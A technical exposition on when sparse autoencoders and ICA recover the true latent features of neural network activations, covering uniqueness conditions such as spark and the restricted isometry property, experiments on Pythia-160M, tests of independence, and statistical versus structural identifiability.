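Recovering the dictionary doesn't always determine the codes. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with five perpendicular atoms and a sixth, d₆ = d₁ + d₃ + d₅. If the supports are neighbouring pairs around a circle of six, their theorem still guarantees that the dictionary can be recovered. But d₆ − d₅ = d₁ + d₃, so this point has two codes, each with two active atoms. To guarantee that codes with k active atoms are unique, every set of 2k atoms must be linearly independent, which is called the spark condition.

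Almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the activations have at least 2k dimensions, but it doesn't limit how much a small error can change the code. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property (RIP), does. As *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) states it, D has this property at order s with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries. Two codes with k active atoms each differ in at most 2k places. If both reconstruct x to within ε, then ‖D(z − z′)‖ is at most 2ε, and RIP at order 2k gives

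‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

For a dictionary of two unit-length atoms, d₁ and d₂, δ is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. Suppose an activation equals d₁, so its code is (1, 0). We then shift the activation by 0.05 at right angles to d₁, an error of 0.25% in squared length, and find the code that reproduces the shifted point.

| Angle between atoms | δ | Code after the shift | Largest magnification of an error |
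|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | (1.00, 0.05) | 1.0 |
| 30° | 0.87 | (0.91, 0.10) | 2.7 |
| 10° | 0.985 | (0.72, 0.29) | 8.1 |
| 5° | 0.996 | (0.43, 0.57) | 16.2 |

When two atoms are 5 degrees apart, an error barely visible in a plot of reconstruction quality moves more than half of the activation from one atom to the other. Two atoms 0.1 degrees apart still satisfy the spark condition, but they can magnify an error about 800 times.

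### Two autoencoders trained on the same activations

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply these ideas to autoencoders. Suppose we train the same kind of autoencoder twice, on unlimited data from one distribution, and obtain encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The model is nearly identifiable if a single reordering of the latents, with some signs flipped, brings the two runs close together:

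‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D,

where Π is the matrix that reorders and flips. The definition is only as informative as the two error bounds are small. It concerns statistical identifiability, or agreement between runs, so two runs that learn the same wrong dictionary also satisfy it.

Nelson and colleagues first prove that a stable dictionary doesn't imply stable codes. They construct a dictionary with two perpendicular atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two more in the same plane, such as (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) scaled to unit length. The activation (1, 0.5) has the code (1, 0.5) on the first pair and (0.96, 0.41) on the second. Both codes are exact and equally sparse, but they share no active atom. For any encoder that uses this plane, another encoder reconstructs the data equally well with different supports. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but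 not that training produces them.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) would rule out nearly parallel atoms, but nobody can check it directly for a large dictionary. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 10^170 sets of 80 atoms to test. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the condition only on the union of any two supports that occur in the data, and call this approximate RIP. Nearly parallel atoms don't violate this weaker condition if they never appear in the same union. However, the guarantee holds only for the distribution of activations on which the supports were observed.

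Their main theorem states that two autoencoders agree, up to errors proportional to ε, if

- both dictionaries satisfy approximate RIP with δ below 1;
- for every atom, some two observed supports have only that atom in common;
- the codes on each support vary in all k directions;
- the activations have bounded length, and the reconstruction error is at most ε on every one of them, with ε below a limit.

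The proof follows the same route as Garfinkle and Hillar's, matching flat spaces between the two dictionaries and then intersecting them to find single atoms. The limit on the error is

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α/(8√k(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²),

where ζ measures how varied the codes on a support are. For k = 40 and activations of length 1, even perpendicular atoms and the most varied codes possible (ζ about 1) give a limit of only 0.0066. The bounds are loose below that limit too. With ε = 0.001, they still allow the codes of the two runs to differ by 0.48, when the codes themselves have a length of about 1.

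After the paper was accepted, the researchers formalised the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak. Activations that share a support in one autoencoder may be scattered over many supports in the other, so no group of them determines a flat space there. The repaired assumption requires the codes on each support to fill a region of positive volume. Some support of the second autoencoder must then receive a sizeable share of that region. This is Garfinkle and Hillar's counting argument with volume in place of the number of points. It has a similar drawback, since 4,096 atoms allow more than 10^96 supports of size 40, so the guaranteed value of ζ is minute.

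### What made the codes more stable in practice

Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to the standard TopK autoencoder. AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so a latent can be negative and the dictionary no longer needs separate atoms for opposite directions. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on overlap among atoms that are likely to be active together. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-layer encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. The researchers trained each version several times on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 4,096 atoms and k = 40. They matched the atoms of each pair of runs before comparing the runs.

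| Version | Squared reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries (cosine) | Overlap of active latents | Difference between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. An overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents match, and 0.631 means about 31.

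Signed codes account for the whole gain in overlap on Pythia. The penalty on overlapping atoms, which the theory motivates most directly, reduced the agreement between codes. But when the researchers discarded the encoder and computed codes from the learned dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard sparse-coding algorithm, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, it raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585 even with the ordinary encoder.

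On Pythia, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the least overlap. On synthetic data with random atoms, it reached an overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.113 for TopK. This comparison overstates the encoder's advantage, because the synthetic features took both signs and TopK would have needed two atoms for each. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle on real activations.

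Other evidence suggests that a better encoder can help if training has produced an accurate dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated synthetic activations with about 60 active features and trained a ReLU autoencoder with 3,072 atoms. The learned atoms had an average cosine of 0.983 to the true atoms, but the codes had an MCC of only 0.833. Keeping the dictionary and solving the sparse-coding problem separately for each activation raised the MCC to 0.975. With 12,288 atoms, the average cosine was 0.367, and the same step raised the MCC only from 0.157 to 0.168.

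Choi and colleagues then solved for each code individually throughout training. The MCC between runs averaged 0.78 across two vision models and two language models, 36% higher than the average for six types of autoencoder. But in one Pythia-160M test, 9,767 of the 12,288 atoms never fired until the researchers also corrected the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. They tested only small models, so the gains may not carry over to larger ones.

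### How recovery depends on the sparsity of the features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study when an autoencoder finds the true features of a toy model in which each feature is zero with probability S, independently of the others. They assume that features sharing dimensions have directions at angles of 90 degrees or more, as in a pair of opposite directions or a regular polygon. The autoencoder has no biases or L1 penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. Under these assumptions they derive an optimal solution whose latents are

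ReLU(DᵀDz),

where D holds the true directions and z the true strengths.

This formula is exact if only one feature in a group is active, because its negative overlap with the others keeps them at zero. Two active features interfere. For example, if features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions and have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, the activation contains only their difference, 0.2, and the autoencoder gives strengths of 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking.

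A more severe case has three directions 120 degrees apart. True strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) then give latents of (0.3, 0, 0), so two active features are not detected.

In these examples RIP fails completely. Adding equal amounts of two opposite features leaves the activation unchanged, so no method could recover the strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 from the activation alone. In the three-feature example, the one-layer encoder adds its own error by missing the code (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reproduces the activation exactly with fewer active features than the true code.

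Recovery worsens as features become less sparse and are more often active together. If each feature in a group of g is independently inactive with probability S, then when one is active, at least one other is also active with probability 1 − S^(g−1).

| S | Pair of opposite features | Three features 120° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit as S approaches 1. In their experiment with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to more features on average as S fell. The theory does not cover this experiment, because at most 40 directions in 20 dimensions can all be at least 90 degrees apart.

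The uniqueness theorem also fails in some cases because the loss has no sparsity penalty. Four ReLU latents that point both ways along two perpendicular axes can reconstruct every point in a plane, however the axes are rotated. If the true features are four such directions, rotating all the latents by 45 degrees keeps the loss at zero, even when only one feature is active at a time. An L1 penalty would be needed to select the true axes.

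Training may also miss a good solution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports experiments on synthetic sparse data in which at most 3.6% of the true features in any run had a distinct atom whose cosine similarity to the feature was above 0.95.

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight in the loss to dimensions that seem to mix many features. On Pythia-160M, this led to an average rise of 3.8 percentage points in a score for how well a language model could explain the latents, but latents that are easier to explain are not necessarily closer to the true features.

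### Enough neurons, or sparse enough latents

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study when a network's activations have the linear form that dictionary learning assumes. In their classification setting, labels depend on the true latents z through p(y | z) = softmax(Wz). Let n′ be the rank of W after centring its rows, which is the number of independent latent directions that affect the labels. If the network's representation has at least n′ dimensions, the part of it that affects predictions is a linear function Az when the loss is at its minimum. If it has fewer, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In experiments with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones below eight dimensions, and both fitted almost perfectly at eight or more. A network with too few dimensions would thus violate the linear model behind every dictionary bound described so far.

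Zhou and Klindt offer two ways to recover single latents from a linear mixture. The "complete" one requires exactly as many neurons as latents. It assumes that the latents are nonnegative and follow exponential distributions within each class. The neurons must also be nonnegative, with fixed variance and the smallest possible average squared activation. Mixing latents raises that average. A single exponential latent with variance 1 has an average square of 2, while an equal mixture of two, rescaled to variance 1, has an average square of 3. The optimum therefore gives each neuron one latent. In their tests, moderate departures from the exponential distribution did little harm, but allowing negative latents substantially degraded the alignment between neurons and latents.

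A sparsity assumption allows more latents than dimensions. If at most k latents are active and the true projection satisfies the spark condition, then A satisfies it too, and each activation has a unique k-sparse code. An analyst who knows A could then recover z exactly. Without labels, the analyst also has to learn A, and a practical algorithm may not find the codes even though they are unique. In simulations, sparse inference with supervision recovered the latents almost perfectly, but unsupervised dictionary learning reached an MCC of only about 0.86 with one active latent per input and did notably worse with more.

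### Which conditions researchers have measured on real activations

Reconstruction error is the easiest condition to measure, and current autoencoders exceed the theoretical limit on it. In Nelson and colleagues' Pythia experiments, the activations had length 1 and the average squared error was 0.15 to 0.18, which corresponds to an error of about 0.4 in length. That is about 60 times the largest value of the limit, 0.0066, and the theorem requires every activation to stay within the limit. The theorem therefore can't explain the stability of these autoencoders.

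Nelson and colleagues also measured how well conditioned the dictionaries are. For each activation, they took the 80 atoms with the highest scores, computed the matrix of cosines between them, and averaged the squared deviations of its eigenvalues from 1. Perpendicular atoms would score 0, and 80 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. TopK and AbsTopK both scored 0.183, so this kind of conditioning can't explain AbsTopK's much better agreement. The penalty in iSAE lowered the score to 0.114, close to that of random directions.

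A low average score doesn't establish approximate RIP, because δ depends on the worst eigenvalue. Two identical atoms among the 80 would make δ equal to 1 and void the guarantee, but would add only 0.025 to the score. Even random directions would typically have a δ of about 0.75.

Measuring overlap across the whole dictionary can be misleading. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares autoencoders on pretrained vision models by the total overlap between one atom and a group of others. Standard autoencoders learned dictionaries with little overlap as a whole, but the atoms they activated together often interfered. An autoencoder based on matching pursuit showed the opposite pattern. This supports checking the atoms that are active together, as approximate RIP requires.

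*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that strong overlap among feature directions is probably unavoidable in language models. It describes recent work in which researchers fine-tune the language model together with the autoencoder and force the atoms to be perpendicular. This meets the low-overlap condition by changing the network, so the resulting features may not describe the original model.

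Nelson and colleagues didn't measure whether the conditions on supports and on the variety of codes hold. The condition on supports would be simple to test by searching the recorded codes for two supports that share only a given atom. But a dictionary with absorbed features could pass this test, because the latent for "starts with S" can stay off when the latent for "snake" fires.

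## Which false assumptions leave a trace in the data?

Analysts who can't check an assumption directly can look for its consequences in the data, but some of these consequences hold even when the assumption is false. With data from two conditions, for example, some rotation angle always makes two outputs uncorrelated in both, so finding that angle is no evidence that the latents are uncorrelated. An assumption is testable only to the extent that it restricts the data's distribution more than is needed to fix the coordinates.

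### Counting the surplus

Gaussian latents leave no surplus, because their covariance doesn't even fix the axes. With three latents, three angles of rotation remain free.

Non-Gaussian latents carry more information, for instance in their fourth-order cumulants. Three latents have 15 of these. If the latents are independent, 12 are zero on the true axes, and only the three excess kurtoses can be nonzero. The analyst finds the axes by choosing three rotation angles, which accounts for three of the zeros. The other nine are extra restrictions, which data with dependent latents will usually violate.

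Pairwise mean independence, the weaker assumption that knowing one latent never changes the expected value of another, sets only six entries to zero. Subtracting the three angles leaves three restrictions to test. The same subtraction works for any number of latents, because Ribot and colleagues give the number of free entries under both assumptions.

| Latents | Distinct entries | Angles | Surplus, independence | Surplus, pairwise mean independence |
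|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 70 | 10 | 55 | 10 |
| 10 | 715 | 45 | 660 | 45 |

The weaker assumption, pairwise mean independence, is more likely to be true but harder to refute. In the EEG recordings, which had five components, the choice of axes could account for 10 of the 20 zeros that this assumption requires, so its low residual of 0.09 is weaker support than it looks.

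Cumulants of other orders add restrictions without adding angles. Three latents have ten third-order cumulants, and independence sets seven of them to zero. The same three angles must satisfy the restrictions from both orders, so the surplus of restrictions over angles rises from 9 to 16.

### Residual dependence after ICA

*Estimating Mutual Information* (2003) examines how independent the components found by ICA are, and describes this as the most basic test of the method and a neglected one. The test can reveal a badly chosen prior. When the latents were uniform, the L1 rule returned axes 45 degrees from the true ones. The outputs y₁ and y₂ along those axes are uncorrelated, but the average of y₁²y₂² is 0.4, whereas it would be 1 for independent outputs with variance 1. A hundred samples are enough to detect the difference.

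*Independent Component Analysis via Distance Covariance* (Matteson and Tsay, 2013) develops a test that responds to every kind of dependence. Distance covariance compares the distances between samples in one variable with the distances between the same samples in another, and is zero only if the two variables are independent. The test adds up the distance covariances between each output and all the later ones.

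This total is hard to judge by itself, because ICA has already fitted the axes to make the outputs look independent. Matteson and Tsay therefore create reference data in which the outputs are independent. They shuffle each output separately across samples, which removes any dependence, then mix the shuffled outputs with the estimated A and run ICA again. If the original total exceeds 95% of the reference totals, the test rejects independence at the 5% level. Rerunning ICA each time accounts for the angles it can adjust, as subtracting them does in the count.

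Matteson and Tsay applied their independence test to data on 100 American cities, using population, population density, the percentage of nonwhite residents and the crime rate. The statistic was 2.52 for the original variables and 1.59 for the principal components, and the test rejected independence for both. For the ICA outputs it was 0.04, with a p-value of 0.37. This result shows only that the data from these 100 cities don't contradict the existence of independent components, although Matteson and Tsay conclude that such components exist for these data.

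The method also assumes independent samples. Two unrelated series that both drift slowly can look dependent, and shuffling removes the drift from the reference data but not from the original. For monthly unemployment rates in six states, Matteson and Tsay first had to remove the dependence over time with a separate model. Neighbouring activations in a text share much of their content, so an analyst would do better to take one token from each of many texts.

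Another weakness of the statistic is that it depends on the arbitrary order of the outputs, as Hallin, Meintanis and Nordhausen (2024) point out in *Consistent Distribution-Free Affine-Invariant Tests for the Validity of Independent Component Models*. Their test compares the joint distribution of the outputs with the product of the separate distributions. It rejects a true model at exactly the chosen rate and, given enough data, detects any false one.

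Even a perfect test of independence can't show that the axes are right. Hallin and colleagues note that if several latents are Gaussian, the data determine the non-Gaussian ones but determine the Gaussian ones only up to a rotation among themselves. An analyst whose outputs pass the test therefore also has to check that at most one of them looks Gaussian.

These tests were built for data with few dimensions. Liu, Wang and Lopes (2026), in *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Independent Component Models in High Dimensions*, found only three earlier papers with tests of this kind, and none used an example with more than 20 dimensions. One obstacle in higher dimensions is whitening, which requires inverting a covariance matrix that the analyst can estimate only roughly.

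Their test avoids whitening by estimating the excess kurtosis in two ways. Suppose that p observed variables are independent, with variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis K. The average fourth power of each variable is then 3 + K, and the variance of the squared length of x is p(2 + K). Each quantity gives an estimate of K, and dependence between the variables makes the two estimates differ. For example, let 100 Gaussian variables share a random scale whose square has mean 1 and variance 0.1. Each variable then has an excess kurtosis of 0.3, but the estimate from the squared length is 10.2.

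In simulations with 400 samples and 100 to 600 dimensions, the test rejected true models 3% to 7% of the time, close to the target of 5%. It achieves this by testing a narrower model than ICA's. Liu and colleagues assume that all the latents have the same distribution and that A is the symmetric square root of the covariance matrix, which leaves no rotation to estimate. Two independent Laplace latents rotated by 45 degrees violate the assumption about A, since the squared length implies an excess kurtosis of 3 but the single variables have an excess kurtosis of 1.5. The test can therefore reject data that ICA would separate perfectly.

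A rejection doesn't prove that the axes are wrong either. The earlier example had two pairwise mean independent latents with excess kurtoses of 3 and 6, and a cumulant C that measures their tendency to be large together. ICA found the true axes when C was 0.5 but not when it was 2, although a test on a large sample would reject independence in both cases.

The cumulants that remain in the outputs can tell the two cases apart:

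| C between the true latents | Error in the axes | E(y₁³y₂) | E(y₁y₂³) | C between the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0° | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 45° | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Pairwise mean independence requires the two middle entries to be zero. They are zero only on the correct axes, so an analyst who rejects full independence should then test this weaker assumption. But if the two kurtoses were equal, the middle entries would also be zero on axes rotated by 45 degrees, and the test would not distinguish them from the correct ones.

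### Why nonlinear ICA passes every test

With unrestricted nonlinear mixing there is no surplus at all. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction by Darmois, from 1952, that turns any two dependent variables into independent ones. It keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with

z = P(x₂ lies below its observed value | x₁).

If x₁ is a child's age and x₂ is the child's height, z is the height percentile among children of the same age. Percentiles are spread evenly at every age, so z is independent of age. Age and percentile together determine height exactly. An analyst could instead start from height and compute the percentile of a child's age among children of the same height, which gives a different pair of independent latents that also fits perfectly. The analyst could also start from any smooth mixture of age and height.

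The construction works for any continuous distribution, so no such distribution can show that the assumption of independent latents is false. If a flexible nonlinear ICA model returns dependent outputs, the cause must be the training or the architecture, because some choice of f would have made the outputs independent.

### Held-out conditions

Restrictions return when the same mixing function has to apply in several conditions. Suppose doctors convert height to a percentile with growth charts from one country, then use the same charts in a country where children start their growth spurt earlier. The percentiles in the second country will be unusually high around the age of the growth spurt, so they are no longer independent of age. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that every additional segment or condition adds its own independence constraints. In a time series, different lags also add constraints.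 Darmois's construction makes z independent of x₁ at the same moment, but not of x₁ a minute earlier.

The surplus is easy to count when mixing is linear and the analyst assumes that the latents are uncorrelated in every condition. For n latents and m conditions, the covariances contain

(m − 2) × n(n − 1)/2

more restrictions than the model needs. Two conditions leave none, and every further condition adds one restriction for each pair of latents. Ten latents and five conditions give 135.

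An analyst can use this surplus by fitting the axes on some conditions and checking them on another. In the earlier example, the variances went from 1 and 1 in condition 1 to 4 and 1 in condition 2, and overlooking a covariance of 0.5 rotated the axes by 9.2 degrees without worsening the fit. The analyst can check those axes by computing the correlation between their outputs in a third condition.

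| Variances in condition 3 | Covariance in condition 3 | Correlation between the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 7 and 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first version of condition 3 exposes the false assumption. The second doesn't, because every change from condition 1 is exactly twice as large as in condition 2, so the same wrong axes remove the correlation from both. A held-out condition is informative only if it changes the latents differently from the conditions used for fitting. An analyst who has already used texts on contract law may therefore learn more from one text on cookery than from ten more on contract law.

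When the check fails, the analyst doesn't know which assumption is false. The latents may be dependent given the label, or the label may have changed the mixing function.

### A test of the sparse linear hypothesis

Given enough activations, the hypothesis that they are exactly sparse imposes far more restrictions than a dictionary can absorb. It describes each activation of d numbers by k strengths and a choice of atoms, so each activation adds d − k restrictions, while a dictionary of m atoms has only m(d − 1) free parameters. With 768 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and k = 40, as in the Pythia autoencoders, about 4,300 activations impose as many restrictions as the dictionary has free parameters.

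Those autoencoders left 15% to 18% of the squared length unexplained. That error would refute an exact model with 4,096 features, but a defender of the sparse linear hypothesis can attribute it to noise, imperfect training or rarer features that did not fit in the dictionary. If the hypothesis allows unlimited error of these kinds, it rules out very little.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg look for predictions that hold even when the dictionary is too small. They assume that a model represents a text x by the vector f(x) = Az(x), where z(x) lists the strengths of M features. These strengths are never negative, and at most K features are active on any text. They also assume that A satisfies the lower bound in the restricted isometry property, so clearly different sparse codes never produce nearly the same vector.

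Their uniqueness theorem compares this "atomic" dictionary with any other dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly and is equally well behaved. It assumes that every combination of K features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths. Suppose the atomic dictionary has M = 1,000 features, with at most K = 10 active at once. Any alternative that also has 1,000 features and at most 10 active must be the same dictionary in a different order. No alternative can reproduce the vectors with at most 9 active features, and one with only 999 features must have at least 20 active on some text.

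The proof of the last claim writes each true direction as a combination of rival directions. If the rival dictionary never needs 2K active features, then any K true directions together use fewer than 2K rival ones. Any 2K true directions use at least 2K rival ones, because they are linearly independent. It follows that every true direction can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary can't be smaller than the true one.

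The theorem doesn't show that atomic features exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers might doubt the postulate because the conclusion is so strong. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which no trained autoencoder achieves.

Their recovery principle covers dictionaries with m latents, where m is smaller than M. Let pᵢ be the fraction of texts on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all features rarer than the m most common. The dictionary recovers feature i if

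pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where the constant C doesn't depend on m or M. The sparsity has to be right, the loss has to be within a constant factor of the best possible, and every feature must sometimes occur without any given other one.

A latent that combines two concepts is inefficient when they occur separately. A latent for "tree beside a sidewalk" saves space if the two usually appear together, but describing a tree alone then requires another latent to cancel the sidewalk. A version of the principle for hierarchies allows "golden retriever" to occur only with "dog". The directions remain ambiguous in that case, but the theorem still guarantees latents for both concepts that fire on nearly the right texts.

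Three predictions follow:

- many features of a small autoencoder reappear in every larger one trained on the same data;
- autoencoders trained on different data share the features that are common in both;
- a large enough autoencoder has latents for broad features as well as for the narrower features beneath them.

Peng and colleagues tested them on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn each text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model, raising k from 32 to 128 as the autoencoders grew. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one match.

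When matched by direction, 73% of the features in the 4,096-latent autoencoders for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger autoencoders. Matching latents by when they fire gave 60% and 66%. Training the 4,096-latent autoencoders with k = 128 lowered the direction-based figures to 59% and 64%. In the larger autoencoders, common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts.

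The prediction about different data was tested by training autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five collections of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Pairs of these autoencoders shared 26% to 59% of their features. The directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) overlapped by at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

The tested hierarchies were the spelling of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. At every level, the best single latent was on average most accurate in autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For example, in the autoencoder with 512 latents, one latent for the letter "a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" latent fired instead. With 131,072 latents, the figure was back to 95%.

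The recovery of the letter "a" is weaker evidence for the effect of size than it appears. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller autoencoders the same k as the largest, so too few active latents may have caused it. This fits the experiments in which a low L0 alone mixed features.

### Which rivals predict the same results?

The theorem's predictions are loose. If feature frequencies fall as 1/i², the number of features it guarantees will be recovered grows only as the square root of m, the number of latents. With 32 times as many latents, the guaranteed number rises less than sixfold. Simulations recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also doesn't predict how many features should persist, so a result of 20% instead of 70% would not have refuted it.

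Chance can't explain the matches, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. PCA is a stronger baseline than chance, but it is still easy to outperform. If two principal components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them by a large angle within their plane. Few individual directions will then match, even when both data sets vary in the same plane.

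Curved features are a harder case. Suppose one autoencoder tiles a circle with 8 evenly spaced latents and a larger one tiles it with 24. However we rotate the two sets, each of the 8 directions lies within 7.5 degrees of one of the 24, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.99. All 8 would count as persistent, although the circle has no preferred directions.

A stricter count by Peng and colleagues, which accepted a pair only if neither latent had another possible partner above 0.7, largely rules out this explanation for the overlap between data sets. If the explanation were correct, each of the 8 directions would have six or seven partners among the 24, and the count would exclude them. But the shares barely changed, ending up between 25% and 57%.

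The stricter count still includes a plane that each autoencoder represents with four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes. If the axes are arbitrary, those of two autoencoders may differ by any angle. But each latent in one autoencoder is always within 45 degrees of a latent in the other, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707. Every latent therefore has a match, and almost always only one, even though the data don't determine which axes are right.

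A threshold close to 1 would distinguish the two hypotheses. At a threshold of 0.95, only about 40% of random rotations in the plane would produce matches, but the recovery principle applies at every threshold below 1 if the features are common enough. Peng and colleagues varied the threshold for persistence between 0.5 and 0.8, which is too low to tell the hypotheses apart.

Another alternative to the atomic hypothesis is that the autoencoders learned the same mixtures of features. A latent that combines two perpendicular features equally also has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them. All the autoencoders used the same kind of encoder, and most of the texts were questions, answers or reference passages. If legal content and a formal tone go together in every collection, every autoencoder may learn the same blend of the two. A better test would use a collection in which features that normally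 occur together appear separately. Under the atomic hypothesis, their latents would stay the same, whereas blended latents should change.

It is also possible that the latents mark dense clusters of similar texts. Peng and colleagues compared autoencoders with K-means, a method that assigns each text to one cluster. They found that clusters became smaller as their number grew, while larger autoencoders kept roughly as many common features and added rarer ones. But K-means clusters have to shrink on average, because they can't overlap. Nested clusters wouldn't have to, so a fairer comparison would match their centres across sizes and data sets in the same way as the latents.

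### Comparing two priors

An analyst with real activations can start by fitting the data under two priors that differ in the assumption most in doubt. ReLU and TopK autoencoders are a poor pair for testing whether tokens are independent, because both treat every token separately. BatchTopK and Temporal Feature Analysis are a better pair, and their codes differed sharply at the same reconstruction error.

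The two fits should use separate halves of the data. On a single sample, fits with different priors can pick up the same accidental pattern and agree on axes that would not appear in a new sample. If the coordinates differ between the halves, refitting the model with each prior on the other half shows whether the prior or the sample caused the difference.

The analyst next tests the surplus restrictions on data that neither fit used. For ICA, the analyst tests the outputs for dependence and Gaussian shape. For a model with an auxiliary variable, the analyst checks a new condition. For sparse autoencoders, the analyst can check whether latents keep their directions when the mix of texts changes, and whether their decoder directions overlap more than they should. With millions of activations, nearly every restriction will fail by some amount, so the size of the failure matters more than the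 p-value.

The examples with two latents show how the results can combine. The two priors are the L1 rule and the rule that maximises absolute excess kurtosis.

| True latents | L1 rule finds | Kurtosis rule finds | Outputs independent? | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | True axes | True axes | Both fits | The axes |
| Uniform | Axes 45° off | True axes | Kurtosis rule only | The kurtosis rule's axes |
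| Gaussian | Arbitrary axes | Arbitrary axes | Both fits | The covariance only |
| z₁ and 0.6z₁ + 0.8e | z₁ and e | z₁ and e | Both fits | Independent components z₁ and e |

When two priors give different answers for uniform latents, the test of independence can distinguish between them. For Gaussian latents no test can, so the analyst should report only what every rotation leaves unchanged, which in higher dimensions is often a subspace. For example, if two dictionaries divide the days of the week among different latents that span the same plane, the analyst can report the plane and the arrangement of the days within it. The analyst should report an individual latent only if both priors give nearly parallel directions for it.

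In the last row, the true latents are correlated, but z₁ and e are independent Laplace variables, so more data would only strengthen the evidence that z₁ and e are independent. The distribution of the activations cannot show that the network's second feature is 0.6z₁ + 0.8e instead of e.

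## Do agreement between runs and good scores show that the coordinates are right?

An analyst who can't compare learned latents with the true ones can still retrain the model and check whether it learns the same latents again. If it does, they aren't due to the random seed, but they may still be wrong. For example, when the network's features are z₁ and 0.6z₁ + 0.8e, every successful run of ICA returns z₁ and e instead.

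In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call a model statistically identifiable if independent training runs produce the same representation, and structurally identifiable if that representation matches the variables that generated the data.

### Agreement with another run and agreement with the truth

Both definitions allow an error ε. Let f and f′ be the representations from two runs that reach the lowest possible expected loss, and let u be the true latents as a function of x. H is the set of coordinate changes we choose to ignore, such as rotations, or reorderings with sign flips.

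Latent coordinates are statistically identifiable to within ε if, for any two runs with learned representations f and f′, some transformation h in H satisfies ‖f − h(f′)‖ ≤ ε. They are structurally identifiable to within ε if, for every run, some h in H satisfies ‖h(f) − u‖ ≤ ε, where u is the true latent coordinates.

The norm is the largest difference over almost all inputs, so good agreement on average isn't enough. If H contains only rigid motions and two runs are each within ε of u, they are within 2ε of each other. Structural identifiability therefore implies statistical identifiability, with at most twice the error. The converse fails because runs can agree on the wrong coordinates. For example, every run of the L1 rule on uniform latents settles on axes 45 degrees from the true ones.

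The paper's main theorem guarantees agreement without assuming anything about u. Suppose a network computes g(f(x)), where f is the part up to the layer of interest and g is the rest. Assume that every optimal run computes the same output. Two runs can still divide the work between f and g differently. But if g stretches or shrinks short distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then going forward through one run's g and back through the other's changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)². As in Buchholz and Schölkopf's argument about rigidity, a map that distorts distances so little must be close to a rigid motion. The theorem gives

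ε = cΔ√(2L + L²),

where c and Δ don't depend on the network. Because of the square root, even a small distortion allows a sizeable error. With L = 0.01 the bound is 0.14cΔ, and with L = 0.1 it is 0.46cΔ.

A second theorem uses ICA to remove the remaining rotation. If we whiten each run's representation and apply ICA, the runs agree up to reordering and sign flips, with an error of Kε + K′ε² for some constants K and K′. This only requires the ICA objective to pick out the same axes in every run, whether or not they are the true ones, so the agreement can come entirely from the criterion that ICA adds.

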